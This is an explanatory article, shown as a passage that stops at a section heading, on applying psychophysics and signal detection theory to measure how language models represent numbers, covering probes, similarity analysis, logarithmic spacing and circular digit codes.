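# Measuring how neural networks represent magnitudes, probabilities and similarity

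## Weber's law, hidden states and the basic measurements

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Much of that text concerns quantities such as prices, dates, distances and odds, which the network has to represent as patterns of internal activity. Researchers have begun to measure these patterns with methods from neuroscience and from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates the size of a stimulus to how people perceive it. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue for borrowing such methods because computer scientists have built systems they do not understand, and cognitive scientists have worked on a similar problem for about seventy years.

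Suppose a model reads "47" and "83" and correctly answers that 83 is larger. The answer is weak evidence of how the model represents the two sizes, because very different processes could produce it. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, raised the same problem about people. An educated adult almost never makes a mistake about which of two digits is larger, but might be comparing magnitudes (as one compares two weights in the hand), recalling a stored fact about the pair, or counting from one digit to the other. Moyer and Landauer measured response times to find out which. Understanding their result requires some older findings about how people judge weights and lights.

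### The scales of Weber, Fechner and Stevens

In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can detect between two weights grows with the weights themselves. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026), in *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, give Weber's law in its usual form:

ΔS = k × S

Here S is the size of the stimulus, ΔS is the smallest increase a person can detect, and the constant k is the Weber fraction. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, someone holding 50 grams notices an extra 10 grams, while someone holding 500 grams needs an extra 100. Whether a person notices a change therefore depends on the ratio of the two sizes rather than their difference. The numbers 47 and 83 differ by 36, and so do 947 and 983, but for the second pair that is a difference of less than 4 percent. An observer who compared numbers the way people compare weights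 would find the first pair easy to tell apart and the second very hard.

Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics with a treatise of 1860, turned this fact about thresholds into a claim about sensation. He assumed that every just noticeable step adds the same amount to what a person feels. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, the steps upward from 10 run 12, 14.4, 17.3 and so on, and it takes about 12.6 of them to reach 100. It then takes another 12.6 to get from 100 to 1,000. Equal ratios in the stimulus produce equal differences in sensation, which is the defining property of a logarithm:

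ψ = k log S

where ψ is the perceived magnitude and k is now a scaling constant. On this scale 47 and 83 lie about 3.1 steps apart, and 947 and 983 only a fifth of a step.

In the 1950s, S. S. Stevens objected to Fechner's account. He asked people to rate intensities directly with numbers, and found that the ratings ψ followed a power function of intensity S, ψ = k × S^β, with an exponent β that varied from one sense to another. Stevens held that equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios, whereas Fechner held that they produce equal sensation differences. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, cite exponents of 0.33 for the brightness of a small visual target and 3.5 for electric shock to the fingertips. Doubling the light therefore makes the target look about 1.26 times as bright, and doubling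 the current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong. An exponent below 1 compresses the scale and an exponent above 1 stretches it. With an exponent of exactly 1, sensation is proportional to the stimulus, which is roughly true of how people judge the length of a line.

The exponent is convenient for work on networks because it describes the competing scales with a single parameter. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, treats β = 1 as even spacing and β close to 0 as logarithmic spacing. The spacing is logarithmic near 0 because, when β is very small but nonzero, S^β is approximately 1 + β log S, so differences between its values are proportional to differences between logarithms.

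Discrimination thresholds alone don't show how an internal scale is spaced, so Fechner needed a further assumption to infer a logarithmic scale from them. Whether someone can tell two stimuli apart depends on both the distance between the internal responses and how much those responses fluctuate. Weber's law follows from a logarithmic scale with constant noise, but it also follows from an evenly spaced scale whose noise grows in proportion to the stimulus, so that 50 has a spread of 10 and 500 a spread of 100. Zhou and colleagues show that the law is compatible with a power function of any exponent, provided the noise grows in proportion to the average response.

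Researchers who study people's sense of time have debated for decades whether its internal scale is logarithmic with constant noise or evenly spaced with noise that grows with duration. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana describe the results as mixed and note that nobody has access to the internal representations. This obstacle largely disappears with an open language model, because anyone who has the weights can record the internal states.

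### Thresholds, and the time it takes to compare digits

People do not switch abruptly from missing a difference to noticing it, so a threshold needs a definition. Psychologists present the same comparison many times and plot how often the respondent calls the test stimulus larger. The resulting curve is the psychometric function, and a common choice for its shape is the logistic:

Ψ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp[−b(x − a)])

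In this formula, x is the size of the test stimulus or its logarithm, a is the value of x at which half the answers are "larger", and b sets the steepness of the curve. One standard definition of the threshold is the distance in x from the 50 percent point to the 75 percent point, which for this curve is 1.10 divided by b. If x is a logarithm and the Weber fraction is 0.2, then b is about 6.0. An observer with this Weber fraction would call 83 larger than 47 about 97 percent of the time, and 983 larger than 947 about 56 percent of the time.

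The Weber fraction depends on whether the curve is fitted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana draw two logistic curves, one in milliseconds and one in log milliseconds, that agree at their 25 and 50 percent points and look identical. For a standard of 500 milliseconds, the first gives a threshold of 76.9 milliseconds, or a Weber fraction of 0.15, and the second gives 90.8 milliseconds, or 0.18. In their own experiment on the duration of sounds, the curve in milliseconds fitted better in only 7 of 45 datasets. Two published Weber fractions are comparable only if they are based on the same definition of the threshold.

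Similar effects appear when people compare digits, even though digits have no weight or brightness. Moyer and Landauer found that people pick the larger of two digits faster when the digits are further apart in value, so choosing between 2 and 9 takes less time than choosing between 2 and 3. Other experimenters found that, at a fixed distance, people compare small numbers faster than large ones. A noisy, compressed scale of magnitude would produce both effects, but one would not expect either if people were looking up stored facts.

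Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990), in *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?*, had 35 French volunteers press one key if a number between 11 and 99 was larger than 55 and another if it was smaller. The units digit affected response times even when the tens digit was enough to decide, whereas someone working digit by digit would take equally long over 71 and 79. Response times closely followed the logarithm of the number's distance from 55 (a correlation of .91, ignoring its sign), and errors rose from 0.2 percent at the extremes to 6.8 percent in the fifties. But response times also jumped by 84 milliseconds between 49 and 50, compared with about 13 milliseconds between neighbouring numbers, and a pure magnitude scale would not produce a step at a decade boundary. A model in which people compare tens and units at the same time could also explain the data. The researchers still favoured the view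 that people compare whole magnitudes, partly because the rival model predicted that showing the units before the tens would change the units' influence, and it did not.

Like people, a language model receives "47" and "83" as symbols and could pick the larger number by comparing only the tens digits. The dispute over whether people compare digits or whole magnitudes therefore applies to language models almost unchanged.

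### Sensitivity and criterion

Answers depend both on the evidence and on how inclined the respondent is to give one answer over another. A respondent inclined to say "yes" to questions such as "Is the first number larger than the second?" will get most of the true cases right and many of the false ones wrong, whatever the quality of its information. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, separates the two influences. It assumes that each question produces an amount of evidence that varies from trial to trial, and that the respondent says "yes" whenever this amount exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion.

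Two rates describe the behaviour. The hit rate H is the share of "yes" answers among the questions where "yes" is right, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of "yes" answers where "no" is right. From these the theory derives a sensitivity, d′, and a criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a hit rate of .9332 and a false-alarm rate of .3085. The two z-values are 1.50 and −0.50. Sensitivity is then 1.50 + 0.50 = 2.00, which means that the two distributions of evidence lie two standard deviations apart. The criterion is −½ × (1.50 − 0.50) = −0.50, half a standard deviation below the neutral point, and the negative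 sign marks a lean towards "yes". (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which reverses the reading.)

If each kind of question makes up half the test, this respondent is right 81 percent of the time. Moving the criterion to the neutral point would raise that to 84 percent, even though the underlying information would be no better. The gap can be wider, as in an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Two people who both have a d′ of about 2 score 84 and 74 percent on a memory test because the second says "yes" much more freely. The problem also arises with language models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two small open models that are nearly equally accurate at deciding when to call a software tool, although one rarely calls it and the other calls it most of the time.

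The formulas assume that both distributions of evidence are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes/no data alone cannot test this assumption. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z-value, so researchers often add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of signal and noise trials, before calculating the rates.

In a forced choice such as "Which is larger, A or B?", the respondent can compare two amounts of evidence and pick the greater without using a criterion. The share of correct answers then measures sensitivity directly, with a d′ of 2 corresponding to 92 percent correct, but only if the respondent has no prior preference between the options. A language model that favours the label "A" violates this condition, and presenting every pair in both orders will reveal the bias.

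### Inside the network

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position, drawing on the positions before it. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. A hidden state is the list at one position after one layer. Llama-3-8B, one of the open models in Cacioli's study, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so even a short sentence produces hundreds of hidden states.

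An experimenter has to decide which hidden state to examine. Llama-3 treats a number such as 40 as a single token, whereas Mistral-7B, another open model, splits it into separate digits. The hidden state at the "4" of "47" cannot contain information about the 7, because the model has not yet processed it, so researchers usually read the hidden state at the number's last token. They also place the same number in several sentences and average the results, so that effects of the wording are not mistaken for effects of the number. Cacioli used five sentences similar to "The number 40 is a quantity".

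Three questions about hidden states are easily confused but have different answers: whether the size of a number can be decoded from the hidden state, how the sizes are arranged relative to one another, and whether the network uses any of this information when it answers. Weber fractions and d′ describe only the network's answers, so they can't settle any of these questions on their own.

**Decoding.** The usual tool is a linear probe, a regression that predicts the property from the hidden state h:

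estimated size = w · h + b

The experimenter fits the weights w and the constant b on numbers whose sizes are known. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes a linear decoder for brain recordings geometrically, as projecting each pattern of activity onto one axis. If 83 lands further along that axis than 47, and other numbers also land in order of size, a linear decoder can read size from the activity.

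A good fit can mean very little, however. If a network gave every number its own coordinate, set to 1 for that number and 0 for all others, a probe could recover every size perfectly by making each weight equal to its number, although nothing in the code would relate 47 to 48. Real hidden states present a similar problem, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels for a few dozen numbers, even shuffled ones. Cacioli's probe, fitted to 26 numbers, reached a perfect score at every layer, so it could not help in choosing among layers. A sounder test is to fit the probe on some numbers and try it on others, which a probe of the network with separate coordinates would fail.

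**Arrangement.** Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the distances between hidden states and ignores individual axes. The experimenter computes the distance between the hidden states of every pair of items, collects the distances in a table, and correlates it with the table a theory predicts. The example below uses the numbers 5, 10, 47 and 83, which make six pairs. The distances in the last column are invented.

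| Pair | Difference (even spacing) | Log of the ratio (logarithmic spacing) | Distance between hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 47 and 83 | 36 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 10 and 47 | 37 | 1.55 | 0.30 |
| 5 and 47 | 42 | 2.24 | 0.44 |
| 10 and 83 | 73 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| 5 and 83 | 78 | 2.81 | 0.55 |

Researchers normally compare the rank order of the distances, because a theory of spacing does not fix their units. The invented distances have the same order as the distances between the logarithms, with 47 and 83 closest together and 5 and 83 furthest apart, so the rank correlation is 1.00. Even spacing swaps two pairs of adjacent ranks, which lowers the correlation only to 0.89. Any sensible scale puts 5 nearer to 10 than to 83, so rival theories predict similar tables, and a high correlation with one theory is evidence for it only to the extent that it exceeds the correlation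 with its rivals.

The six distances are not independent, because each of the four items enters three of them. The Mantel test therefore tests that correlation for significance by shuffling the item labels, recomputing the correlation, and counting how often the shuffled labels give a correlation at least as high as the real ones. Four items allow only 24 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.04. Cacioli used 26 numbers, which make 325 pairs, and 10,000 shuffles.

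Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that the table of distances stays the same if someone reorders the coordinates or rotates the whole set of patterns. Researchers can therefore compare two networks that have no coordinates in common, or a network with a brain, but they cannot tell from the table which coordinates carry the information. RSA and probes can also disagree without either being wrong. A hidden state contains much besides size, including the digits, how common the number is and the surrounding grammar, and all of it adds to the distances. Size might occupy its own axis, which a probe finds easily, while contributing little to the table. In the extreme case, the private-coordinate network, the probe fits perfectly even though every pair of numbers is equally far apart.

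Probes and distance tables can show that a pattern is present in a network, but not whether it affects the network's output. Activation patching tests for an effect by changing a hidden state. In the simplest version, an experimenter runs the model on a sentence containing "83" and saves a hidden state, then runs the model on the same sentence with "47" and replaces the corresponding state with the saved one. If the model now answers as though it had read 83, the answer depends on the hidden state at that layer and position. This does not show that the answer depends on the number's size, because the saved state also holds the digits 8 and 3 and everything else about the number.

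A narrower version moves the hidden state a chosen distance along one direction:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction that a probe has linked to size, and α is the strength of the push. Cacioli applied pushes of four strengths on 200 comparison questions and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed. Any push disturbs a network somewhat, so Cacioli did the same with ten random directions. An effect counts as evidence about size only if it is larger than the effects of the random directions.

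A push that has no effect is harder to interpret. The model may not use size at that layer, or it may use a curved or digit-based code that a straight-line push does not affect. Cacioli found the clearest arrangement in later layers but the causal effects in early ones, and claims the negative result only for linear interventions of this kind.

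## Are numbers spaced evenly or logarithmically?

Published findings on how language models space numbers seem to conflict. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, concluded from linear probes that models encode numbers linearly. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found that the gaps between numbers shrink as the numbers grow, roughly as on a logarithmic scale. Much of the conflict comes from the word "linear", which can mean either that numbers are evenly spaced or that a linear probe can recover their values. When the numbers cover a wide range, the measured intervals mostly fit a logarithmic scale better than an even one, but some models fit it poorly, and part of the shrinking comes from how many digits a number has.

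### Three rules for distance

Each account predicts how far apart the hidden states of two numbers a and b should be:

even spacing: d = |a − b|

logarithmic spacing: d = |log a − log b|

power-law spacing: d = |a^β − b^β|

Three pairs of numbers show how much the predictions differ (with natural logarithms, and β set to 0.5 as an example).

| Pair | Even | Logarithmic | Power law, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
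| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| 100 and 101 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With even spacing, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 100 and 101, whereas with logarithmic spacing they are about 70 times further apart than 100 and 101. Logarithmic spacing also puts 1 and 2 as far apart as 10 and 20, because both pairs have a ratio of two. Under the power law, the spacing changes from even to logarithmic as β falls from 1 towards 0. At β = 0.01, the gap between 10 and 20 is only 2 percent larger than the gap between 1 and 2, so an estimate of 0.01 means the spacing is practically logarithmic.

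### Projecting the numbers onto a line

Principal component analysis (PCA) can show how a network spaces numbers. It finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most and reduces each hidden state to a single coordinate along that direction. PCA doesn't use the numbers' values, so any numerical order in the coordinates comes from the network.

AlQuabeh and colleagues gave six open models prompts that equated three numbers with themselves and then presented a fourth number followed by an equals sign. They recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign and kept only the numbers that the model went on to repeat correctly. The numbers came in groups: 1 to 20, then 40 numbers around 100, 40 around 1,000, and so on. After projecting the hidden states onto the first principal component, they averaged each group and fitted the steps between neighbouring groups with a growth rate r:

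step from group i to group i + 1 ≈ α × r^i

On an even scale every step is ten times as long as the one before, so r = 10. On a logarithmic scale all steps have the same length and r = 1. (The paper calls this index β, but it is not Stevens's exponent. A power law with exponent β gives r = 10^β.)

In five of the six models, the projected numbers were close to their true order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. Their growth rates ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 in Llama-3.2-1B. A rate below 1 means more compression than a logarithm, and even the highest rate corresponds to a Stevens exponent of only 0.12. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 1.14, but its rank correlation was 0.41, so its numbers were too far out of order for their spacing to mean much.

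A number gains one digit with each factor of ten, so a network that represented only the length of its input would also seem to have a logarithmic number line. AlQuabeh and colleagues tested for this with random letter strings of matching lengths. The main component captured less of the variation for letters (16 to 24 percent) than for numbers (31 to 60 percent), so they conclude that numbers have a line-like structure of their own. But in Pythia and Mistral-7B, the letter strings fell in order of length with a rank correlation of 0.89 and growth rates of 0.53 and 0.60, so length alone can produce an orderly, compressed line in these models.

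The measured spacing also depends on the choice of projection. Partial least squares (PLS) looks for the direction that varies most closely with a target, in this case the numbers themselves. The growth rate for Mistral-7B was 1.05 under PCA and 14.87 under PLS, which is higher than even spacing would give. However, the PLS figure had a standard deviation of 8.28 and came from a different layer. AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that PLS pulls the projection towards the spacing of its target, so evenly spaced targets tend to produce a more evenly spaced line.

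In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the language parts of seven models that process both images and text. They gave each one the sentence "The number is n." for every n from 1 to 100, used PCA at the twelfth layer, and fitted a straight line and a logarithm to the first principal component. For four of the seven, all from the Qwen family and with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the logarithm explained 93 to 95 percent of the variance and the straight line 70 to 76 percent. A straight line explains about 80 percent of the variance of a perfect logarithm over this range, so the straight-line figures are not evidence that the spacing is partly even. Neither curve fitted Vicuna-7B well (29 percent for the logarithm and 21 for the line). In the text part of CLIP, an older and smaller model, the line fitted better than the logarithm, with 37 percent against 17.

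A narrow range makes the two scales even harder to tell apart. Over the digits 1 to 9, a straight line explains 91 percent of the variance of a logarithm. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) related the similarity of digits' hidden states to the differences between the digits and to their ratios, and found near-perfect fits for both. Results on single digits are therefore very weak evidence about which scale a network uses.

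### What a linear probe can and cannot show

Zhu and colleagues worked with much larger numbers. They wrote 9,000 addition problems, a thousand for each length from two to ten digits, and ran them through two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. Their probes were ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. Because the numbers ranged from tens to billions, they trained every probe to predict the logarithm of the number:

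log₂ x ≈ w · h + b

A good fit means that the hidden states contain a straight axis along which equal steps multiply the number by equal factors. "Linear" in the title refers to the probe, which predicts the number's logarithm. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses the same logarithmic target. Zhu and colleagues never compared linear targets with logarithmic ones, although Cacioli reports that they found linear targets worked better. Their results do not conflict with logarithmic spacing.

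The probes' predictions correlated highly with the true values from the first layer onward, on problems held out from training. But the numbers ranged from two to ten digits, and digit count alone accounts for about 99 percent of the variance in log₂ x. At the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions formed flat bands, one for each length, and values of the same length separated only in later layers. The hidden states do carry more than length, because the probes did better on the real numbers than on random numbers of the same length that never appeared in the problem. Still, at every layer fewer than half the predictions fell within 1 percent of the true value. Small nonlinear networks did no better as probes, which suggests that the imprecision was not just due to the probes being linear.

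A linear probe can also succeed at predicting x itself from a logarithmic code. Over a narrow range the logarithm is nearly straight, and over a wide range the probe can combine several coordinates to undo the curve. Suppose a network stores each number as the pair (u, u²), where u is its logarithm to base 10. The numbers 1, 10 and 100 then sit at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the following probe returns all three exactly:

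estimate = 1 − 31.5u + 40.5u²

The probe fits perfectly even though the code is not evenly spaced, because two weights and a constant can match any three labels, including 7, 2 and 5. It learned no rule that extends to a fourth number, and it estimates 1,000 as 271.

Cacioli's probe has the same weakness because it fits 4,096 weights to 26 numbers. Cacioli acknowledges this and checked the probe's direction against the first principal component, which had to correlate above 0.80 with the logarithm of the number. This check is somewhat informative because PCA doesn't use the labels.

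Overfitting remains a problem even with far more data. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained probes on 4,000 numbers from ordinary web text to predict each number's order of magnitude (0 for numbers below 10, 1 for numbers below 100, and so on). In two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, the probes explained more than 93 percent of the variance in the training data. On 1,000 held-out examples, they explained 54 to 69 percent at the best layers, and at deeper layers of the larger Gemma model the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

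Bassi and Tomar also averaged the hidden states for each order of magnitude and applied PCA to the averages. The first component explained only 40 to 62 percent of the variation, and the magnitudes showed no clear order along the components. Their experiment can't be used to distinguish even from logarithmic spacing, because the labels were already logarithmic. But it raises doubt about how well the number lines found with artificial prompts generalize to ordinary text, where a number may be a year, a price or a football score. The differences between such contexts may outweigh the differences in size.

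### Comparing tables of distances

Cacioli's main evidence is the distances between numbers' hidden states, which do not depend on the probe. Cacioli used 26 numbers (1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000) and averaged each number's hidden state over the five carrier sentences. The two main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the main analysis covered the upper 16 of each model's 32 layers. For each of the 325 pairs of numbers, Cacioli computed the straight-line distance between the hidden states at every layer, and also the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them.

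Two comparisons then tested the theories. The first was the rank correlation of representational similarity analysis. The second fitted the sizes of the distances:

measured distance = A + B × predicted distance

Cacioli compared these fits by explained variance and by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The even and logarithmic models each have two parameters, so AIC ranks them in the same order as explained variance does. The penalty affects only comparisons with the power law, which has a third parameter, β.

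The Mantel test, which shuffles the number labels, supplies the significance level for the rank correlation. Its p-value is:

p = share of shuffles π for which ρ(d[π(i), π(j)], t[i, j]) ≥ ρ(d[i, j], t[i, j])

Here d is the measured distance, t is the theoretical distance and ρ is the rank correlation between them. A small p-value rules out only the possibility that the measured and theoretical distances are unrelated, and theoretical distances based on even spacing could easily give a small p-value too.

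The evidence for logarithmic spacing is therefore that it fits much better than even spacing. At the layers of Llama where the pattern was strongest, the measured distances correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic table and at 0.51 to 0.69 with the evenly spaced one. Logarithmic spacing explained 83 to 88 percent of the variance in the distances, compared with 14 to 32 percent for even spacing. It also fit better at all 16 layers in both models and under both measures of distance. The estimated exponent β was about 0.01. Cacioli calls this stronger compression than in any human sense, but Stevens's exponents come from people's numerical ratings rather than distances between internal states, so the two kinds of exponent are hard to compare.

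Durations from one second to a year and lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres gave similar results. The power law had the better AIC for durations at 9 of the 16 layers in Llama and 4 in Mistral, so durations may be compressed somewhat less than logarithmically. The same duration in two different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", produced less similar hidden states than two different durations in the same unit. The models therefore did not place equal durations at one point on a common scale of time.

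Llama's base version, which had not been instruction-tuned, had a correlation of 0.95, so the spacing arises while the model learns to predict text. Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B, where the logarithmic table again fit better than the even one at all 14 layers in the main range and β was again 0.01. The fit was looser, though. Outside the final layer, where Cacioli suspects an artefact, the correlation reached at most 0.79, and the logarithm of the number explained at most 54 percent of the variance in Qwen's distances.

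### Tokens, digits and word frequency

Large numbers have more digits than small ones, often take up more tokens, and are rarer in text. Any of these differences, rather than size itself, could produce distances that look logarithmic.

Token count is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out, at least in Llama, where 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens. Restricting the analysis to those 25 changed the explained variance by only 0.006. The same check is impossible in Mistral, which splits all 26 numbers into several tokens, but its distances follow the same pattern.

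Digit count affects the distances between number representations. Cacioli attributed 55 to 63 percent of the variance in these distances to the logarithm of the number and 8 to 15 percent to the digit count. The digit count's share is small, but these figures depend on the range of numbers. Between 1 and 1,000, the logarithm varies a great deal, while the digit count changes only three times.

A follow-up experiment looked closely at the places where it changes. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested six models on the numbers 4 to 20 and on 13 numbers from 70 to 130. The study compared the plain logarithmic distance with a version that adds a fixed jump whenever two numbers have different digit counts:

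d = |log a − log b| + 1 if a and b differ in digit count

The version with the jump fitted better than the plain logarithm at every layer in the main range of all six models. The jump raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.02 to 0.09 around 10 and 0.16 to 0.48 around 100. For the numbers from 70 to 130, it raised the best correlation from 0.44 to 0.68 in instruction-tuned Llama and from 0.14 to 0.32 in Mistral. A false boundary at 15 gave no improvement, and one at 150 gave very little.

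Llama shows the jump between "9" and "10" even though it reads each as a single token, so the jump does not require a change in token count. It resembles the extra delay that Dehaene and colleagues found between 49 and 50 in people. In the models, the step at 100 is much larger than the steps around it, so a logarithm describes the broad arrangement from 1 to 1,000 much better than it describes the arrangement of 95, 99 and 105.

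Word frequency is harder to separate from size. In the web text that Cacioli counted, the frequency of a whole number n falls roughly in proportion to n^−0.77. Log frequency therefore falls linearly with log n, so a network that arranged numbers purely by log frequency would give almost the same ranking of distances as one that arranged them by log size. Cacioli's control used 26 nouns with a similar spread of probabilities. The distances between them correlated with the nouns' meanings (0.41 to 0.66) but hardly with their frequency (0.04 to 0.17), so frequency alone evidently does not arrange words along a scale. But nouns also differ in meaning in many ways, and the control cannot show that frequency contributes nothing among numbers. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that, in the same models, a number's frequency closely tracks how much its hidden state varies from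 sentence to sentence.

### What the distance tables leave open

Rank correlations ignore the sizes of the distances and use only their order. *Geometric Stability* (2026) proves that the correlation stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the distances, such as squaring them. Squaring the numbers before computing the distances, however, can change the order, which is why rank correlations can distinguish even spacing from logarithmic spacing. They are much worse at distinguishing similar scales. Under a power law with β = 0.1, the step from 100 to 1,000 is about 1.26 times as long as the step from 10 to 100, compared with ten times as long on an even scale. A power law this shallow ranks most pairs as a logarithm does, and Cacioli accepts that any smooth compression would give similar correlations. The fits to the sizes of the distances narrow the choice somewhat,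 but Cacioli compared only three curves.

A network can produce logarithmic distances without storing a logarithm. For example, each coordinate might respond most strongly to one magnitude and more weakly to its neighbours, with every response equally wide when measured as a ratio. Two hidden states would then move apart as the ratio between their numbers grew, until the responses no longer overlapped. The distance table would look largely logarithmic, although no single coordinate held a logarithm. Cacioli therefore limits the claim to the distances and does not extend it to the format behind them.

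Features that vary strongly can also hide others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that similarity analysis can mislead when some features influence a representation more than others do. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe periodic features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Cacioli planned to search for periodic structure only if the three distance models fitted badly, and they never did. Such features would have been hard to see anyway, because 16 of Cacioli's 26 numbers are multiples of ten, and each of these features has the same value at all multiples of ten.

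## Digits, circles and helices in number codes

On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, the step from 1 to 2 takes up 10 percent of the length and the step from 947 to 948 about 0.015 percent. A network that stored numbers only on such a scale would need extremely precise hidden states to add three-digit numbers correctly, yet several open models of modest size rarely get such sums wrong. In these models, researchers have found a second kind of code that wraps numbers around circles and preserves their exact values.

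### Placing numbers on circles

Suppose the ten digits sit at equal intervals around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The digit d then has two coordinates:

circle(d) = (cos 2πd/10, sin 2πd/10)

On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring digits are 0.62 apart and opposite digits, such as 2 and 7, are 2 apart. The digits 9 and 0 are also neighbours. Reversing the sign of both coordinates moves a digit to the opposite side of the circle, which adds five to it and drops any carry.

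A circle can also represent whole numbers. A circle of period T puts the number n at (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T), so numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a point. A period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a period of 10 separates numbers by their last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined four such circles with a linear coordinate:

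B(n) = [n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this a generalized helix because, with only one circle, the numbers would form an ordinary helix as the linear coordinate increased. To fit it to a network, they approximate each hidden state as C × B(n), where the matrix C gives each of the nine entries of B(n) a size and a direction. The table shows these entries for three numbers before C rescales them.

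| Component | 37 | 38 | 47 | Distance from 37 to 38 | Distance from 37 to 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 37 | 38 | 47 | 1 | 10 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) | 1.18 | 0 |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) | 0.62 | 0 |
| Period 100 | (−0.68, 0.73) | (−0.73, 0.68) | (−0.98, 0.19) | 0.06 | 0.62 |

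The linear coordinate and the circle of period 100 place 37 close to 38, while the three shorter circles place 37 and 47 at the same point. The circle of period 100 in principle distinguishes all numbers below 100, but 37 and 38 are so close on it that slight noise would swap them. When it is combined with the circle of period 10, it only has to identify which ten the number is in, and the shorter circle gives the last digit.

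In a code with one circle for each decimal digit, the tens circle puts all the numbers from 30 to 39 at one point, whereas the position on the circle of period 100 shifts slightly with every number. If the tens and units circles are the same size, 37 is as far from 38 as from 47, because each pair differs by one step in one digit.

### Decimal digits in the hidden states

The first evidence for a digit code came from models' mistakes. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. When the model compared numbers that differed in only one digit, it chose wrongly in 6 percent of cases if the units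 differed, 3 percent if the tens differed and 8 percent if the hundreds differed. If the model used a noisy magnitude scale, 121 and 122 would be far harder to compare than 121 and 921.

To look for digits inside the model, Levy and Geva fitted a probe P for each digit position, with two outputs that should land near circle(d). The angle of the output then gives the digit:

estimated digit = (10 / 2π) × angle of P × h

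Levy and Geva fitted the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from the third onward, the probes got every digit right for 91 percent of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral-7B. When the researchers wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20 percent, although base 5 did better. A single circle for the whole value, which is equivalent to base 2,000, gave the right number less than 1 percent of the time. Llama's tokenizer doesn't explain the preference for base 10, since it encodes every number up to 999 as one token. Although fitted only on numerals, the probes also worked to some extent on the words "zero" to "fifty", reaching 69 percent accuracy at the best layer.

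Levy and Geva then tested whether editing a digit's representation would change the model's answer. They gave Llama prompts of the form "x + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the hidden state's components along the two directions of one probe. This should add five to the digit modulo 10, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15 percent of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10 percent for the tens digit. In about half the cases the answer was close, typically with the edited digit off by one. A comparable edit along a linear magnitude direction produced the intended number less than 1 percent of the time.

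So the circles affect the output, but the edit missed its exact target at least 85 percent of the time. The edit also had to be strong, and Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed components by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may hold other representations of the number, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3.

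### The helix in addition

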